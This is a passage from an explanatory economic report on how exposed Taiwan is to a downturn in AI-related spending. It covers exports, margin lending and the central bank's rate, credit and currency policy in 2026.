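The IMF warned in these assessments that a reassessment of AI profits and productivity could sharply reduce investment, bring down share prices, tighten credit and harm economies in the technology supply chain. Taiwan's central bank named much the same problems in the business report it presented two weeks later. Because the bank has drawn on IMF outlooks before, this agreement shows that its concern is mainstream but is only weak evidence that it is correct.

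The loss in the IMF's AI scenario is similar in size to the net loss from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, though spread over a longer period. According to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026), the closure would have cut world growth in 2026 by 0.9 percentage points if nobody had adapted. The net loss was about 0.3 points after countries rerouted oil, drew down stocks and produced more elsewhere. A central bank can reasonably list a risk of this size among the main uncertainties for the world economy without basing its main forecast on it.

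### Why a correction might stay contained

Shares in other companies may fall less than AI shares. They had performed unevenly in 2026, and in the dot-com crash many ordinary companies did much better than technology companies. Vamvakidis told Yicai that an AI correction might not affect other sectors at first, but that the effects could spread later because the wider economy depends on AI investment and on spending by people who own AI shares.

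The largest cloud companies also have a lot of cash. Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at the rating agency Moody's, pointed out that they entered the boom with ample reserves. They could pay their debts and finish many half-built data centers even after a bad year, which would give suppliers time to adjust. This argument has become weaker as they have borrowed more. Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, writes that in two years their share of new investment-grade bonds rose from less than 1% to 10%. (Kristalina Georgieva heads the IMF.)

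Finally, an AI slowdown would free resources for other uses. Data centers compete with factories and households for electricity, and AI companies compete with other borrowers for money. If AI demand fell, some companies that could not afford a new factory in 2026 might build one. The shift would take time, and electricians can move to other projects much more easily than AI server factories can switch products. It would also depend on lenders staying willing to lend, so a contained correction is much more likely if the losses fall mainly on shareholders.

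### Could productivity gains outweigh the losses?

Georgieva estimates that AI could raise world growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade, which would leave world output about 5% higher than without AI. That gain is more than ten times the loss in the IMF's crash scenario. Higher productivity can also last, whereas economies usually recover at least part of the output they lose in a crash.

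Half a point is small compared with the time AI saves on individual tasks. The BIS cites studies in which workers often finished tasks in 20% to 50% less time, but estimates of the gain for whole economies are mostly below 1% a year. Suppose AI cuts the time needed by 30% for tasks that make up a third of all work. It would then save 10% of working time if everyone used it, and 5% if half of all firms did. Spread over ten years, the 5% saving is about half a percentage point a year. The gains could be much larger if AI also automated research and sped up the discovery of new technologies, a possibility the BIS takes seriously.

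Even large productivity gains would not necessarily prevent a crash, because loans come due on fixed dates. Gains that arrive in 2033 would not help a company that defaults in 2028. Georgieva expects some turbulence even if AI eventually delivers gains, because people tend to overestimate what a new technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. She worries that investors will pull out when productivity does not rise immediately.

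## How exposed is Taiwan to a fall in AI spending?

Taiwan is probably more exposed to AI spending than any other economy of its size. A 30% fall in the exports that depend on AI would cause a direct loss of nearly 8% of GDP if they made up all of Taiwan's electronics and computing exports, and about 4% if they made up half. Canceled factories, falling share prices and bad loans could add to the loss, although Taiwan's banks are much healthier than they were in the recession after the dot-com crash.

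### Exports, customers and the stock market

Electronics and computing products made up 78.6% of Taiwan's goods exports in the first five months of 2026, according to the central bank's papers of 18 June. Electronic components, mostly chips, accounted for 33.7%. Computing, communications and audiovisual products, which include servers, accounted for 44.9%, up from 13.5% in 2022. Server makers had expanded in Taiwan after the US-China trade dispute began in 2018, so they had factories there when the AI orders arrived.

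The bank also calculates an index of export concentration. It squares each product group's share of exports, adds up the squares and takes the square root, so a country that exported only one product would score 100. Taiwan averaged 55.0 in the year before April 2025 and 58.5 in the following fourteen months.

Over the same fourteen months, the United States bought 32.3% of Taiwan's exports, up from 24.2% the year before. In 2025 it became Taiwan's largest market for the first time since 1999. Taiwan's exports depend on American companies even more than the 32.3% share suggests, because some of the chips Taiwan sells to Southeast Asia end up in servers for American data centers.

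Taiwan's exports of goods and services equaled about 74% of GDP in 2025, and the ratio will be higher in 2026. The forecasts that DGBAS published in November imply goods exports of about $936 billion and a GDP of a little under $1.1 trillion, so goods exports alone would equal about 86% of GDP. These ratios exaggerate Taiwan's dependence on exports, because export figures include the value of imported parts.

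The trade surplus avoids that problem. It reached a record $23.6 billion in September 2026, according to Commerzbank analysts cited in *Taiwan mit Rekordüberschuss* (2026). Twelve months at that level would equal about a quarter of GDP. But in an AI slump, the surplus would fall by less than exports, because Taiwanese companies would also import fewer parts and machines.

The stock market is also concentrated, with TSMC dominating the main index, the Taiex, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan’s central bank chief urges caution on leverage*. The company already made up more than a third of the index by value at the end of 2024, so a 30% fall in its shares would lower the Taiex by more than 10% even if no other share moved. The index rose 25.73% in 2025 and another 59% by June 2026, according to Focus Taiwan (2026), so it doubled in about eighteen months.

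### What a 30% fall in exports would cost

Taiwan loses only the part of an export's price that it earned at home. Value added is what a producer's output is worth minus the materials and services it bought in, and the value-added rate is that amount as a share of output. The direct loss is therefore:

loss (% of GDP) = exports ÷ GDP × electronics share × value-added rate × fall in exports

The central bank gives value-added rates for 2024 of 51.4% for electronic components and 39.3% for computers and other electronic products. Weighting them by each group's share of exports in 2026 gives about 44.5%. The calculation then runs:

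74% × 78.6% × 44.5% × 30% ≈ 7.7% of GDP

The first three numbers multiply to about 26%, the share of GDP that Taiwan earns directly from exporting these products. That looks about right. The bank's figures imply that the whole electronics industry added NT$5.7 trillion of value in 2024, between a fifth and a quarter of GDP, and the industry has grown much faster than the rest of the economy since then.

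Some of these exports, such as laptops, phone chips and car parts, are not for AI, and the trade statistics do not separate exports by use. The next table therefore shows three possibilities. It assumes that AI-related exports stay 30% below DGBAS's forecast throughout 2027.

| Part of these exports that depends on AI | Direct loss of GDP | Growth in 2027, instead of 6.51% |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.9% | 2.4% |
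| Three-quarters | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| All | 7.7% | −1.7% |

Using the 2026 ratio of exports to GDP would raise the last loss to about 9%. But part of this year's increase in exports reflects higher prices for memory chips, many of which Taiwan imports from South Korea and builds into servers. The 2024 value-added rates are therefore probably too high for 2026.

A 30% fall is a severe assumption. The large cloud companies last cut their capital spending in 2023, by 3%. But hardware orders can fall faster than spending, because customers first use up their stock of chips and servers. Worldwide chip sales fell by about a third in 2001.

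The estimate leaves out several effects that would make the loss bigger. The value-added rate covers only the electronics industry, not the Taiwanese firms that sell it cooling systems, metal cabinets, electricity or construction work. Chipmakers with idle machines would also stop building factories. Their employees and shareholders would spend less, and the shops and restaurants that depend on that spending would then cut their own.

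Other omissions could make the effect on growth smaller. Companies that make servers both in Taiwan and abroad might close foreign production lines first. Buyers who have paid in advance or signed long contracts cannot all cancel at once. Part of the fall in spending could also come from lower prices. If suppliers shipped as many servers as before at 30% less, the growth rate would hardly change, because it excludes price changes, but profits and tax revenue would fall sharply.

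### The recession of 2001

According to official figures, Taiwan's GDP grew 6.3% in 2000 and then shrank by about 1.4% in 2001, after the dot-com collapse. Exports fell by about 17% in US dollars. Unemployment rose from 3.0% to 4.6%, and kept rising in 2002 even though the economy had started to grow again.

The same formula would have badly underestimated that recession. Goods exports equaled about two-fifths of GDP at the time, and electronics and computing products made up 41.4% of exports, according to the central bank. The industry's value-added rate averaged 27.6% between 2000 and 2010. So Taiwan earned a little under 5% of its GDP directly from these exports, and a 30% fall in them would have cut GDP by about 1.4%. Growth actually fell by almost eight percentage points.

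Much of the rest came from private companies cutting their investment by more than a fifth in 2001. Other exports also fell because the world economy was slowing, and Taiwan's banks were in poor condition, with more than 7% of their loans overdue. The dot-com crash did not cause all of this, so it would be wrong to multiply the direct loss of 7.7% by five. But the experience suggests that the total loss from an AI slump could be much larger than the direct loss.

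The biggest difference from 2001 is the size of the industry. Exports of electronics and computing products now contribute about five times as large a share of Taiwan's GDP as in 2001, partly because Taiwan exports more of them and partly because it does more valuable work, such as making and packaging advanced chips. Higher margins give companies more room to cut prices before cutting jobs, but a lost order costs the economy more than it used to.

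Taiwan's finances are much stronger than in 2001, however. The central bank's Financial Stability Report found that the share of company loans that were bad had fallen to another record low at the end of 2025, and that listed companies had moderate debts. Foreign exchange reserves were $605.07 billion at the end of May 2026, according to Focus Taiwan, several times their 2001 level. Taiwan's largest customers are also now profitable cloud companies instead of internet start-ups running out of cash.

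The same chapter warned that profits and the ability to repay debt were diverging between industries, which the central bank thought might affect the quality of banks' loans. Electronics companies are now the stronger borrowers. If an AI slump weakened them too, banks would have fewer healthy customers to offset losses elsewhere.

### Borrowing to buy shares

An AI slump would also affect Taiwan through its own banks. Bank loans and investments were 9.43% higher at the end of August 2026 than a year earlier, according to SETN's report on the central bank's October submission. Growth had averaged 7.94% in the first five months of the year. Some of the money went to companies that needed it to fill AI orders, but individuals were also borrowing to invest.

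According to the central bank's June papers, lending other than property loans grew by NT$4.96 trillion between June 2024 and May 2026. Credit related to stock market activity accounted for NT$1.87 trillion of that growth, almost twice the NT$1.02 trillion for loans to manufacturers, even though industry was booming.

Brokers lend directly to investors as well, in the form of margin loans, which the investor secures with the shares. These loans came to NT$1.2546 trillion at the end of May, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to Washinmura's *Taiwan Stock Market Booms* (2026), a summary of a CNA report. (Banks fund some of the brokers, so this figure overlaps with the bank's NT$1.87 trillion.)

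Suppose an investor buys shares for NT$1 million, using NT$400,000 of savings and a margin loan of NT$600,000. Taiwanese brokers generally ask for more money once the shares are worth less than 130% of the loan, or NT$780,000 in this case. The shares reach that level after falling 22%, when the investor has lost 55% of the savings. If the investor doesn't add money, the broker sells the shares. When many investors hold the same shares, those sales push the price down further and trigger more demands for money.

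The investor is much worse off if the NT$400,000 was also borrowed, for example from a bank against a home. After the same 22% fall, the investor owes NT$1 million and has shares worth NT$780,000. The broker can recover its loan by selling the shares, but that leaves only NT$180,000 towards the NT$400,000 owed to the bank.

The wealth effect would also reduce spending by people without debts. If Taiwanese households cut yearly consumption by 3 cents for each dollar lost, a NT$10 trillion loss on their shares would reduce it by NT$300 billion, a little under 1% of GDP. Part of that money would have gone on imports and foreign travel, so the loss to Taiwan's output would be smaller.

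Foreign investors, meanwhile, were selling shares. Governor Yang told legislators in July that this was normal profit-taking and not a panic, according to SETN. That is a reasonable reading, since the index had doubled. But if Taiwanese investors bought the shares with borrowed money, the sales still moved risk from foreign funds to local households and their lenders.

Losses could also come from abroad. Focus Taiwan reported in June that Taiwanese banks had a record $209.01 billion of claims on the United States at the end of March. These claims are less worrying than their size implies, because they include deposits at the Federal Reserve and the total does not show how much went to AI companies. Taiwan's life insurers hold far more foreign bonds than its banks do, so they would probably lose more if American corporate bonds fell in value.

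### The dispute over "four loans under one roof"

By the summer, politicians and the press were using the phrase "four loans under one roof" for people who borrow in several ways at once to buy shares. The four are usually a mortgage, a margin loan, an unsecured personal loan and a car loan. Market analysts told Focus Taiwan that small investors were buying as prices rose for fear of missing out.

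Yang said in June that the phrase was somewhat exaggerated but that the bank would keep watching, according to Yam News. When he appeared before the Finance Committee on 9 July, legislator Kuo Kuo-wen argued that too much bank money was going into AI and shares, sidelining traditional industries and risking a bubble, SETN reported. Yang replied that the bank's policy was still tight and that it was not flooding the market with money.

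On the stacked loans, Yang said that banks use Taiwan's Joint Credit Information Center to check what an applicant already owes, and that excessive borrowing was not widespread. The Next Web reports that he acknowledged money was flowing rapidly into shares but saw no sign of a broad threat to financial stability.

Most of the available figures support Yang. The Financial Stability Report's *Executive Summary* describes household debt burdens as slightly lighter than before, and the Chinese-language summary calls the quality of household credit sound. Only 0.08% of home loans were in default at the end of 2025. Margin loans had doubled in a year, but so had share prices, and the loans were still only about 1% of the market's value.

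These figures would look good in any boom, though, because borrowers seldom default while the shares they bought are rising. The Financial Stability Report also covers developments only up to April, according to the press release *The Bank Releases Financial Stability Report 2026* (2026), so it misses most of the borrowing that worried the legislators. The 1% is reassuring only while prices hold, because a crash would reduce the value of the shares but not the loans.

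The credit checks can stop a bank from lending to someone who already owes too much, but a thousand borrowers could each pass and all put the money into TSMC. A fall in its share price would then hurt all of them at the same time. Brokers would be affected early, because their margin loans equaled 178% of their net worth in May. If they failed to recover a tenth of that money, they would lose about 18% of their net worth.

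Yang was probably right that the four types of loan were not a systemic risk in July, in the sense that they could not have brought down the banks by themselves. The legislators had the better argument about the trend, because credit was growing faster at the end of August than in the spring. To settle the dispute, we would need to know how many people hold several of these loans at once and have put the money into shares, which the totals for each type of loan do not show.

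### Three risks of depending on one industry

The bank set out its own view of Taiwan's concentration in its June papers, in a chapter that is mostly a defense of the country's industrial structure. It credits half a century of government policy, engineering skill and investment for Taiwan's position in the AI supply chain. It then names three risks of too much concentration:

- **Business cycles.** A downturn in technology could make the swings of the whole economy bigger.
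- **Crowding out.** If the industry pushes up the cost of water, electricity, land and labor too far, traditional manufacturers may invest and produce less.
- **Income distribution.** The gains go to particular groups of workers, and most people feel little of them.

The first two reinforce each other. If chipmakers outbid other manufacturers for engineers and electricity during the boom, fewer healthy companies will be left to hire people when it ends. The evidence on incomes is less clear, because the gap between rich and poor households narrowed slightly in 2025, according to official figures.

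Taiwan's growth is clearly K-shaped. Between 2017 and 2024, the real output of the electronics industry grew by 82.5%, while that of traditional manufacturing grew by 5.6%. The central bank pointed out on 5 June that figures for the whole economy can mislead policymakers when industries diverge like this, according to CNA's *央行：AI熱潮引發K型經濟 3面向影響令利率工具受限* (2026).

Two weeks later the bank played down fears of unbalanced growth because exports from traditional industries were recovering (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan's central bank downplays unbalanced economic growth fears*, 2026). They rose 7.7% in the first five months of 2026 and 15.0% in May alone. South Korea's traditional exports were growing at a similar rate. Traditional manufacturers' output was no higher in 2024 than in 2017 in South Korea, and about 5% lower in Japan. Traditional industries are therefore weak outside Taiwan too, and the bank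 mainly blames cheap Chinese goods, American tariffs and weak world demand.

The bank also rejects a comparison with "Dutch disease". In the 1960s the Netherlands grew rich on natural gas while the rest of its manufacturing shrank. Gas production had few links to other Dutch industries, whereas Taiwan's chip and server makers buy from many local suppliers. Most of Taiwan's traditional industries have also moved towards more valuable products. Between 2017 and 2024 the value-added rate rose by 7.3 percentage points in plastics and 4.6 points in textiles, though it fell by 12.3 points in petroleum and coal products. Traditional manufacturers' research spending rose by 47.4%.

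This is a good answer to the charge that AI is destroying Taiwan's other industries, but a weaker one to the worry about concentration. Growth of 5.6% in seven years is less than 1% a year, and traditional manufacturers produced about 6% less in 2024 than at their peak in 2021. The 2026 recovery also starts from a low level.

In one of its most hopeful examples, the bank describes metalworking firms that now make cooling systems and cabinets for AI servers, chemical firms that supply chipmakers, and builders that specialize in chip factories. These firms have found good business and spread the gains from AI to more workers, but they now depend on the same orders as the electronics industry. The statistics count them as traditional manufacturing or construction, so Taiwan could look more diversified while becoming more exposed to AI.

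### The economists' case for diversification

On 13 October, economists at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok said that demand for AI chips was improving Taiwan's outlook, but urged the country to use the boom to diversify its economy and reduce market risks (Focus Taiwan, *Economists see AI boom sustaining Taiwan growth, urge diversification*, 2026). The Taiex fell 960 points on the day the article appeared, after heavy losses in American technology shares.

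The main argument for developing other industries during the boom is that companies have large profits and the government has high tax revenue to invest. Both would shrink in a slump, when Taiwan would need those industries most. New industries also take years to build. Taiwan's chip industry began with a government decision in 1974 and took decades to reach its present position.

Diversifying in other ways is difficult during a boom. Demand from the AI industry has made engineers, land and electricity scarce, so a new industry would have to pay high prices for them. Moving them out of chipmaking would also mean giving up some very profitable work. The central bank considers Taiwan's specialization a response to world demand rather than a failure of its domestic market. This is a fair point, since a small economy cannot be good at everything, and Taiwan would be poorer today if it had held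 back its chip industry to keep the economy balanced.

Even a large change in Taiwan's export mix would reduce the risk only moderately. If electronics and computing products returned to their 2022 share of exports, 55.2%, the direct loss from a 30% fall in these exports would still be about 5.9% of GDP, compared with 7.7% now. Using the same skills to supply other customers might reduce the risk more. Chips for cars and medical devices count as electronics in the trade figures, but their sales do not depend on whether companies such as Microsoft build more data centers.

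Taiwan can also diversify what it owns by investing the savings from its record trade surplus in foreign assets that have little to do with AI. Those assets would give households and the government another source of income if a server factory closed, though they would not keep the factory open. A Taiwanese fund that buys shares in Nvidia and Microsoft instead increases the country's exposure to AI.

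## What has the central bank done about the risk?

The central bank cannot change how much American companies spend on AI or how they pay for it, so it can only try to limit the damage in Taiwan. On 17 September 2026 it kept its main interest rate at 2% for a tenth quarter and loosened its limits on mortgages. It has warned banks about lending for share purchases, but its credit limits still cover only property.

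AI has nevertheless become a factor in interest rate policy. In October 2025 the bank did not include AI in its list of things to consider when adjusting policy. By June 2026 the list included "the development of the AI ecosystem", according to the bank's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Meeting* (2026). But the risk can justify either higher rates during the boom, to discourage people from borrowing to buy shares, or lower rates in a slump, to help companies and households.

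### The interest rate decisions

The discount rate is the interest rate the central bank charges commercial banks for short-term loans. When it rises, banks usually pay more on deposits and charge more for loans. The rate has been 2% since March 2024.

In December 2025 the board voted unanimously to leave it there. One director thought an AI bubble was unlikely but wanted the bank to keep watching (Blanchard, 2026, *Taiwan confident in economic growth but guarded on risks*).

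By June 2026 the vote was 13 to 2. The minutes name Shiu-Sheng Chen and Yi-Ting Li as the opponents, and summarize the arguments for a rate rise without attributing them to anyone. One argument was that consumer prices were rising by more than 2% a year and a rate rise takes time to work, so acting early would do more to keep inflation expectations down. Another was that interest on one-year deposits had fallen below inflation, so savers were losing purchasing power and had a reason to move money into shares.

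Directors in the majority answered that much of the inflation came from oil, and that Taiwanese interest rates do not affect oil supply. They added that growth came mostly from AI industries and that a rate rise would hurt low-income households most. One director argued that holding rates would leave the bank room to respond to future shocks. This argument is hard to accept for an AI slump, because the bank could cut rates further if it had raised them first. In the 2001 recession it cut the discount rate by about 2.5 percentage points, more than the 2 points it could cut now.

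The pressure to act had grown by September. The US Federal Reserve raised its rate by a quarter point hours before the Taiwanese board met, and the European Central Bank had raised rates twice in 2026. The Taiwanese bank raised its own forecast of consumer price inflation for the year from 1.91% to 2.03%, and raised its growth forecast the same day. According to 黃 (2026), in *央行理監事會》通膨連4月破「警戒線」 利率未動也稱緊縮？*, Governor Yang said two directors again opposed holding the rate, for much the same reasons as in June.

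Yang gave several reasons for not following other central banks in raising rates. They had cut rates sharply beforehand, whereas Taiwan had kept its rate fairly high throughout. Most forecasters expected Taiwanese inflation to fall to about 1.8% in 2027 if oil became cheaper, so the bank could wait and watch. He said it would act if inflation clearly picked up again.

This was consistent with the test he had set on 10 June, when he told legislators that a preventive rate rise makes sense only if the bank can foresee sustained inflation over the next six to twelve months, according to PR Times' *On Preventive Rate Hikes, Governor Yang Chin-long Says Inflation Expectations Not Severe* (2026). The test covers only consumer prices, so a boom in shares and borrowing could grow large without meeting it.

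### Why the bank calls the interest rate a blunt tool

In its 5 June post on the K-shaped economy, the bank argued more broadly that figures for the whole economy can mislead because they average industries in very different conditions. If AI industries make up 30% of an economy and grow 35%, while the rest grows 1.5%, the economy grows about 11.5%. An interest rate that suits 11.5% growth would be too high for most companies.

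According to Pan (2026), in *Central Bank: AI Boom Triggers K-Shaped Economy*, the bank pointed to three effects:

- Rich households gain from rising share prices, while inflation erodes the savings of poorer households and makes them rely more on debt.
- The evidence points both ways, since strong industries justify a rate rise and indebted families need a cut.
- A rise affects people unequally. Those with large savings earn more interest and may keep spending, while those with debts have less to spend.

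The same inequality exists between companies. Suppose an AI exporter and a traditional manufacturer each sell NT$10 billion of goods abroad a year, priced in US dollars:

| | AI exporter | Traditional manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before interest | NT$2 billion | NT$500 million |
| Debt | NT$2 billion | NT$5 billion |
| Extra interest if loan rates rise by 1 point | NT$20 million (1% of profit) | NT$50 million (10% of profit) |
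| Lost sales income if the currency gains 3% | About NT$290 million (15% of profit) | About NT$290 million (58% of profit) |

The last row matters because higher interest rates tend to attract money from abroad, which strengthens the currency. The row overstates the loss for companies that import materials, since a stronger currency would make those materials cheaper. Even so, the traditional manufacturer could lose more from a stronger currency than from the extra interest.

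An interest rate rise would also do little to slow AI investment. A chipmaker that expects a 25% return on a new production line will build it whether loans cost 3% or 4%, but a machine-tool maker that expects a 3.5% return will cancel at 4%. The chipmaker's orders also depend on American cloud budgets, while a builder or restaurant depends on Taiwanese customers, some of whom would have larger mortgage payments.

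So the bank is right that a rate rise would be a poor remedy for the economy's overreliance on AI. The argument is weaker as a reason to leave rates alone, because inflation also hits poorer households hardest, as the bank acknowledged in its post. In June, a director who wanted a rise pointed out that more people were working in industries where real pay was falling than a year earlier. Low rates also support share prices, and richer people own most of the shares.

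South Korea had a similar split between chipmakers and everyone else, but raised its rate twice in a row in 2026. Six of the seven board members supported the August rise, though four of the six worried about vulnerable borrowers, according to iNews24's *기준금리 두 번 올린 한은* (2026). One suggested that the government support those borrowers directly. The only member to vote against the rise cited the widening gap between rich and poor, much like the Taiwanese majority. South Korea did have a stronger case for acting, since one member expected core inflation to stay above about 2.5% for some time, while Taiwan's central bank forecast 1.90% in June. (Core inflation leaves out volatile items such as energy.)

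### How AI affects consumer prices

In September, the central bank judged AI-driven inflation to be manageable. That seems surprising given that Taiwan's import prices were 22.33% higher in May 2026 than a year earlier, though consumer prices rose only about 2.2%.

The central bank explains that Taiwanese companies re-export most of the goods that have become expensive. Chips and other electronic components caused much of the price increase, and companies mostly pass it on in their export prices, according to the bank's June slides. If memory for a server costs a manufacturer $1,000 more, the American buyer pays most of the difference. The increase affects a household in Taipei mainly when it buys a phone or a computer.

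AI can also raise prices by increasing wages, bonuses and spending by shareholders. This risk is harder to dismiss, because cheaper imports cannot replace restaurant meals and other local services when demand rises. Service prices were already rising by 2.30% a year in the first five months of 2026, partly because of higher air fares. One director said in June that inflation would largely depend on wages, bonuses and the cost of services.

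Government limits on energy prices also make inflation look lower for now. Another director expected market forces to set prices again in the longer term. The productivity gains that the bank expects to ease the pressure may not have arrived by then.

SETN reports that at the October hearing Yang described 2% inflation as only a reference for policy. This is consistent with a director's remark in June that it is a medium- to long-term target. But it gives the public little idea of how far inflation would have to rise before the bank acted.

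### Reserve requirements and the claim that policy is tight

Banks must keep a set fraction of their deposits at the central bank and cannot lend that money out. Raising this fraction, called the reserve requirement, restrains lending without changing the discount rate. The central bank last raised it in 2024. *Central bank policy rates unchanged* (Hsu, 2024) reports an increase of a quarter of a percentage point in June of that year.

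In May 2026 banks held on average NT$53.5 billion more in reserves than required. A quarter-point increase in the reserve requirement would absorb all of this excess if it applied to NT$21.4 trillion of deposits, and Taiwanese banks hold far more than that. Banks would then have to borrow, sell assets or lend less, unless the central bank supplied more money. Yang said in September that another increase was unnecessary because the central bank could control the amount of money in the banking system in other ways.

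He argued that the bank had in fact kept policy "slightly tight" since 2024. His evidence was M2, a broad measure of money that includes cash and most bank deposits. It was growing by about 6.75% a year, a little above the bank's reference range of 2.5% to 6.5%. But Yang compared it with economic growth plus inflation:

11.48% + 2.03% ≈ 13.5%

By this measure, money was growing only half as fast as the economy's need for it.

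The comparison is reasonable in a normal year, when people and companies need money roughly in proportion to what they buy and sell. It works less well in an export boom, because a chipmaker whose foreign sales double does not need twice as many New Taiwan dollars to pay its staff.

The benchmark also rises when the economy grows faster than expected. It would have been about 11.4% under the bank's June forecasts, but would exceed 15% with the 13.28% growth that DGBAS now expects. The same money growth therefore looks tighter as the boom gets stronger, which is when a central bank should worry most that its policy is too loose. Yang's figures show that the bank has not let the money supply grow excessively, but borrowing could still be easy.

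### Mortgage limits and warnings about share purchases

Taiwan's selective credit controls limit how much a bank may lend against a property. The central bank introduced them to keep lending from concentrating too heavily in real estate, and in June it cited them as an example of the targeted tools that a K-shaped economy needs.

In June 2024 the central bank cut the maximum loan for a second home in Taiwan's six largest cities from 70% of the home's value to 60%. It began to relax this limit in March 2026 and raised it to 70% in September. The buyer of a second home worth NT$10 million now needs at least NT$3 million beyond the loan, compared with NT$4 million under a 60% limit.

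The reason it gave in September was that banks' lending had become less concentrated on property, SETN reports. Property loans fell as a share of all lending, from 37.61% in June 2024 to 35.17% in May 2026. The amount of property lending rose over those two years, but other lending grew faster, and the June minutes single out credit for the stock market.

The central bank could relax its mortgage limits partly because people had borrowed so much to invest in the stock market. Assuming banks had NT$40 trillion of loans in mid-2024, property loans would have fallen only to about 36.7% of total lending without the NT$1.87 trillion of stock market credit added since then. Stock market borrowing therefore produced roughly three-fifths of the fall in the property share. Starting from a total a few trillion higher or lower gives much the same result.

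The bank also had better reasons to relax the limits. Home sales had dropped, price rises had slowed, and more people expected prices to fall. A 30% deposit still protects the lender against a large fall in prices. But in June several directors had seen no need to relax the limits, and one feared that money would move from shares into housing if the stock market cooled. Share prices then swung sharply in July and trading volume fell, shortly before the bank eased.

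The central bank has relied on warnings to address borrowing for share purchases. After the June meeting, it advised banks to watch the growth and risks of this lending. One director said the central bank should consider new measures if people kept using mortgages to buy shares.

The warning had little visible effect. Banks' loans and investments grew 9.36% in the year to May and 9.43% in the year to the end of August, so growth had stopped accelerating but had not slowed. July's market turmoil is at least as likely as the central bank's advice to have stopped the acceleration. The central bank shares responsibility with Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission, which supervises the banks and brokers that make these loans.

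### The weak currency

On 28 October, legislators pressed Yang about the weak New Taiwan dollar and asked whether the bank was defending a particular exchange rate. He denied it and cited the bank's "willow theory", under which the currency should bend with market pressure.

Foreign investors caused much of the pressure on the New Taiwan dollar. When they sell shares in Taiwan, they exchange the proceeds for US dollars, which weakens the local currency. The central bank can slow the fall by selling US dollars from its reserves and buying New Taiwan dollars. In December 2025 a director warned that even a partial sell-off by foreigners could weaken the currency in this way, and by October 2026 this was happening.

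The bank had spent more than 540 billion on steadying the currency, which had lost over 3% of its value, according to a SETN headline about the bank's business report. The headline omits the unit, but it must be New Taiwan dollars, because US$540 billion would be almost all of the country's reserves. The intervention was therefore worth about US$17 billion, or a little under 3% of the reserves.

Selling US dollars also tightens credit, because the New Taiwan dollars the central bank receives leave the banking system. The NT$540 billion was about ten times the spare reserves banks held in May, so the central bank has probably put most of it back by other means.

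A crash in AI shares could require much more. Foreign investors held nearly $1.9 trillion of assets in Taiwan at the end of May, according to CNA, about three times the central bank's reserves. If those assets lost 30% of their value and investors then withdrew a tenth of what was left, they would take out about $133 billion. Covering that would use more than a fifth of the bank's reserves. Letting the currency absorb part of the shock therefore makes sense, though a weaker currency makes imported oil more expensive and cannot restore canceled server orders.

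### Do steady rates feed borrowing and share prices?

Critics argue that when profits and share prices rise quickly and interest rates stay the same, borrowing becomes more attractive because investments earn more relative to what loans cost. Growth in bank loans and investments averaged 6.66% in 2025 and later passed 9%.

Lin Chi-chao, chief economist at Cathay United Bank, said before the September meeting that all the conditions for an interest rate rise were in place, according to Newtalk's *央行17日理監事會登場 升息壓力增、資金趨緊成焦點* (2026). He thought Taiwan, with growth above 11%, could withstand a rise more easily than Japan, South Korea or the United States. He warned that if the central bank held rates without clearly explaining why, markets would doubt its resolve on inflation.

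Lin's view of borrowing, however, was closer to the bank's. He thought the bank was really worried about excessive leverage, and that rising market rates would discourage this without the bank's help. Sun Ming-te, who heads forecasting at TIER, saw the shortage of funds as a sign of overheating and thought a rate rise was possible. But he expected it to hurt companies outside AI, and said higher rates could not solve many of the economy's problems.

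A small rise in interest rates would do little to deter people from buying shares on credit. If the loan rate rose by a quarter point, an investor with NT$1 million of shares and a margin loan of NT$600,000 would pay NT$1,500 more a year, which a 0.15% gain in the shares would cover. The bank would have to raise rates much further to deter that investor, and traditional manufacturers would suffer long before rates got that high.

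Unlike targeted limits, higher interest rates have the advantage of affecting every kind of loan. A household that cannot get a larger mortgage can still take out a personal loan or borrow from a broker, but higher rates make all of these more expensive. A rise would also show that the bank was prepared to act, which might restrain borrowers more than the NT$1,500 does.

The bank's defense of steady rates is convincing only if it uses targeted tools instead. In June it said that a K-shaped economy might need such tools. Three months later it loosened its limits on mortgages and added no limits on borrowing to buy shares, the lending it had warned about. It may have judged that July's fall in trading had reduced the danger, but it is better to limit such borrowing before prices fall, when lenders can refuse new loans without forcing anyone to sell.

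The board had not held its December meeting as of 5 December 2026. The previous year's December meeting was on the 18th, according to the central bank's *Monetary Policy Decision of the Board Meeting (2025Q4)* (2025).
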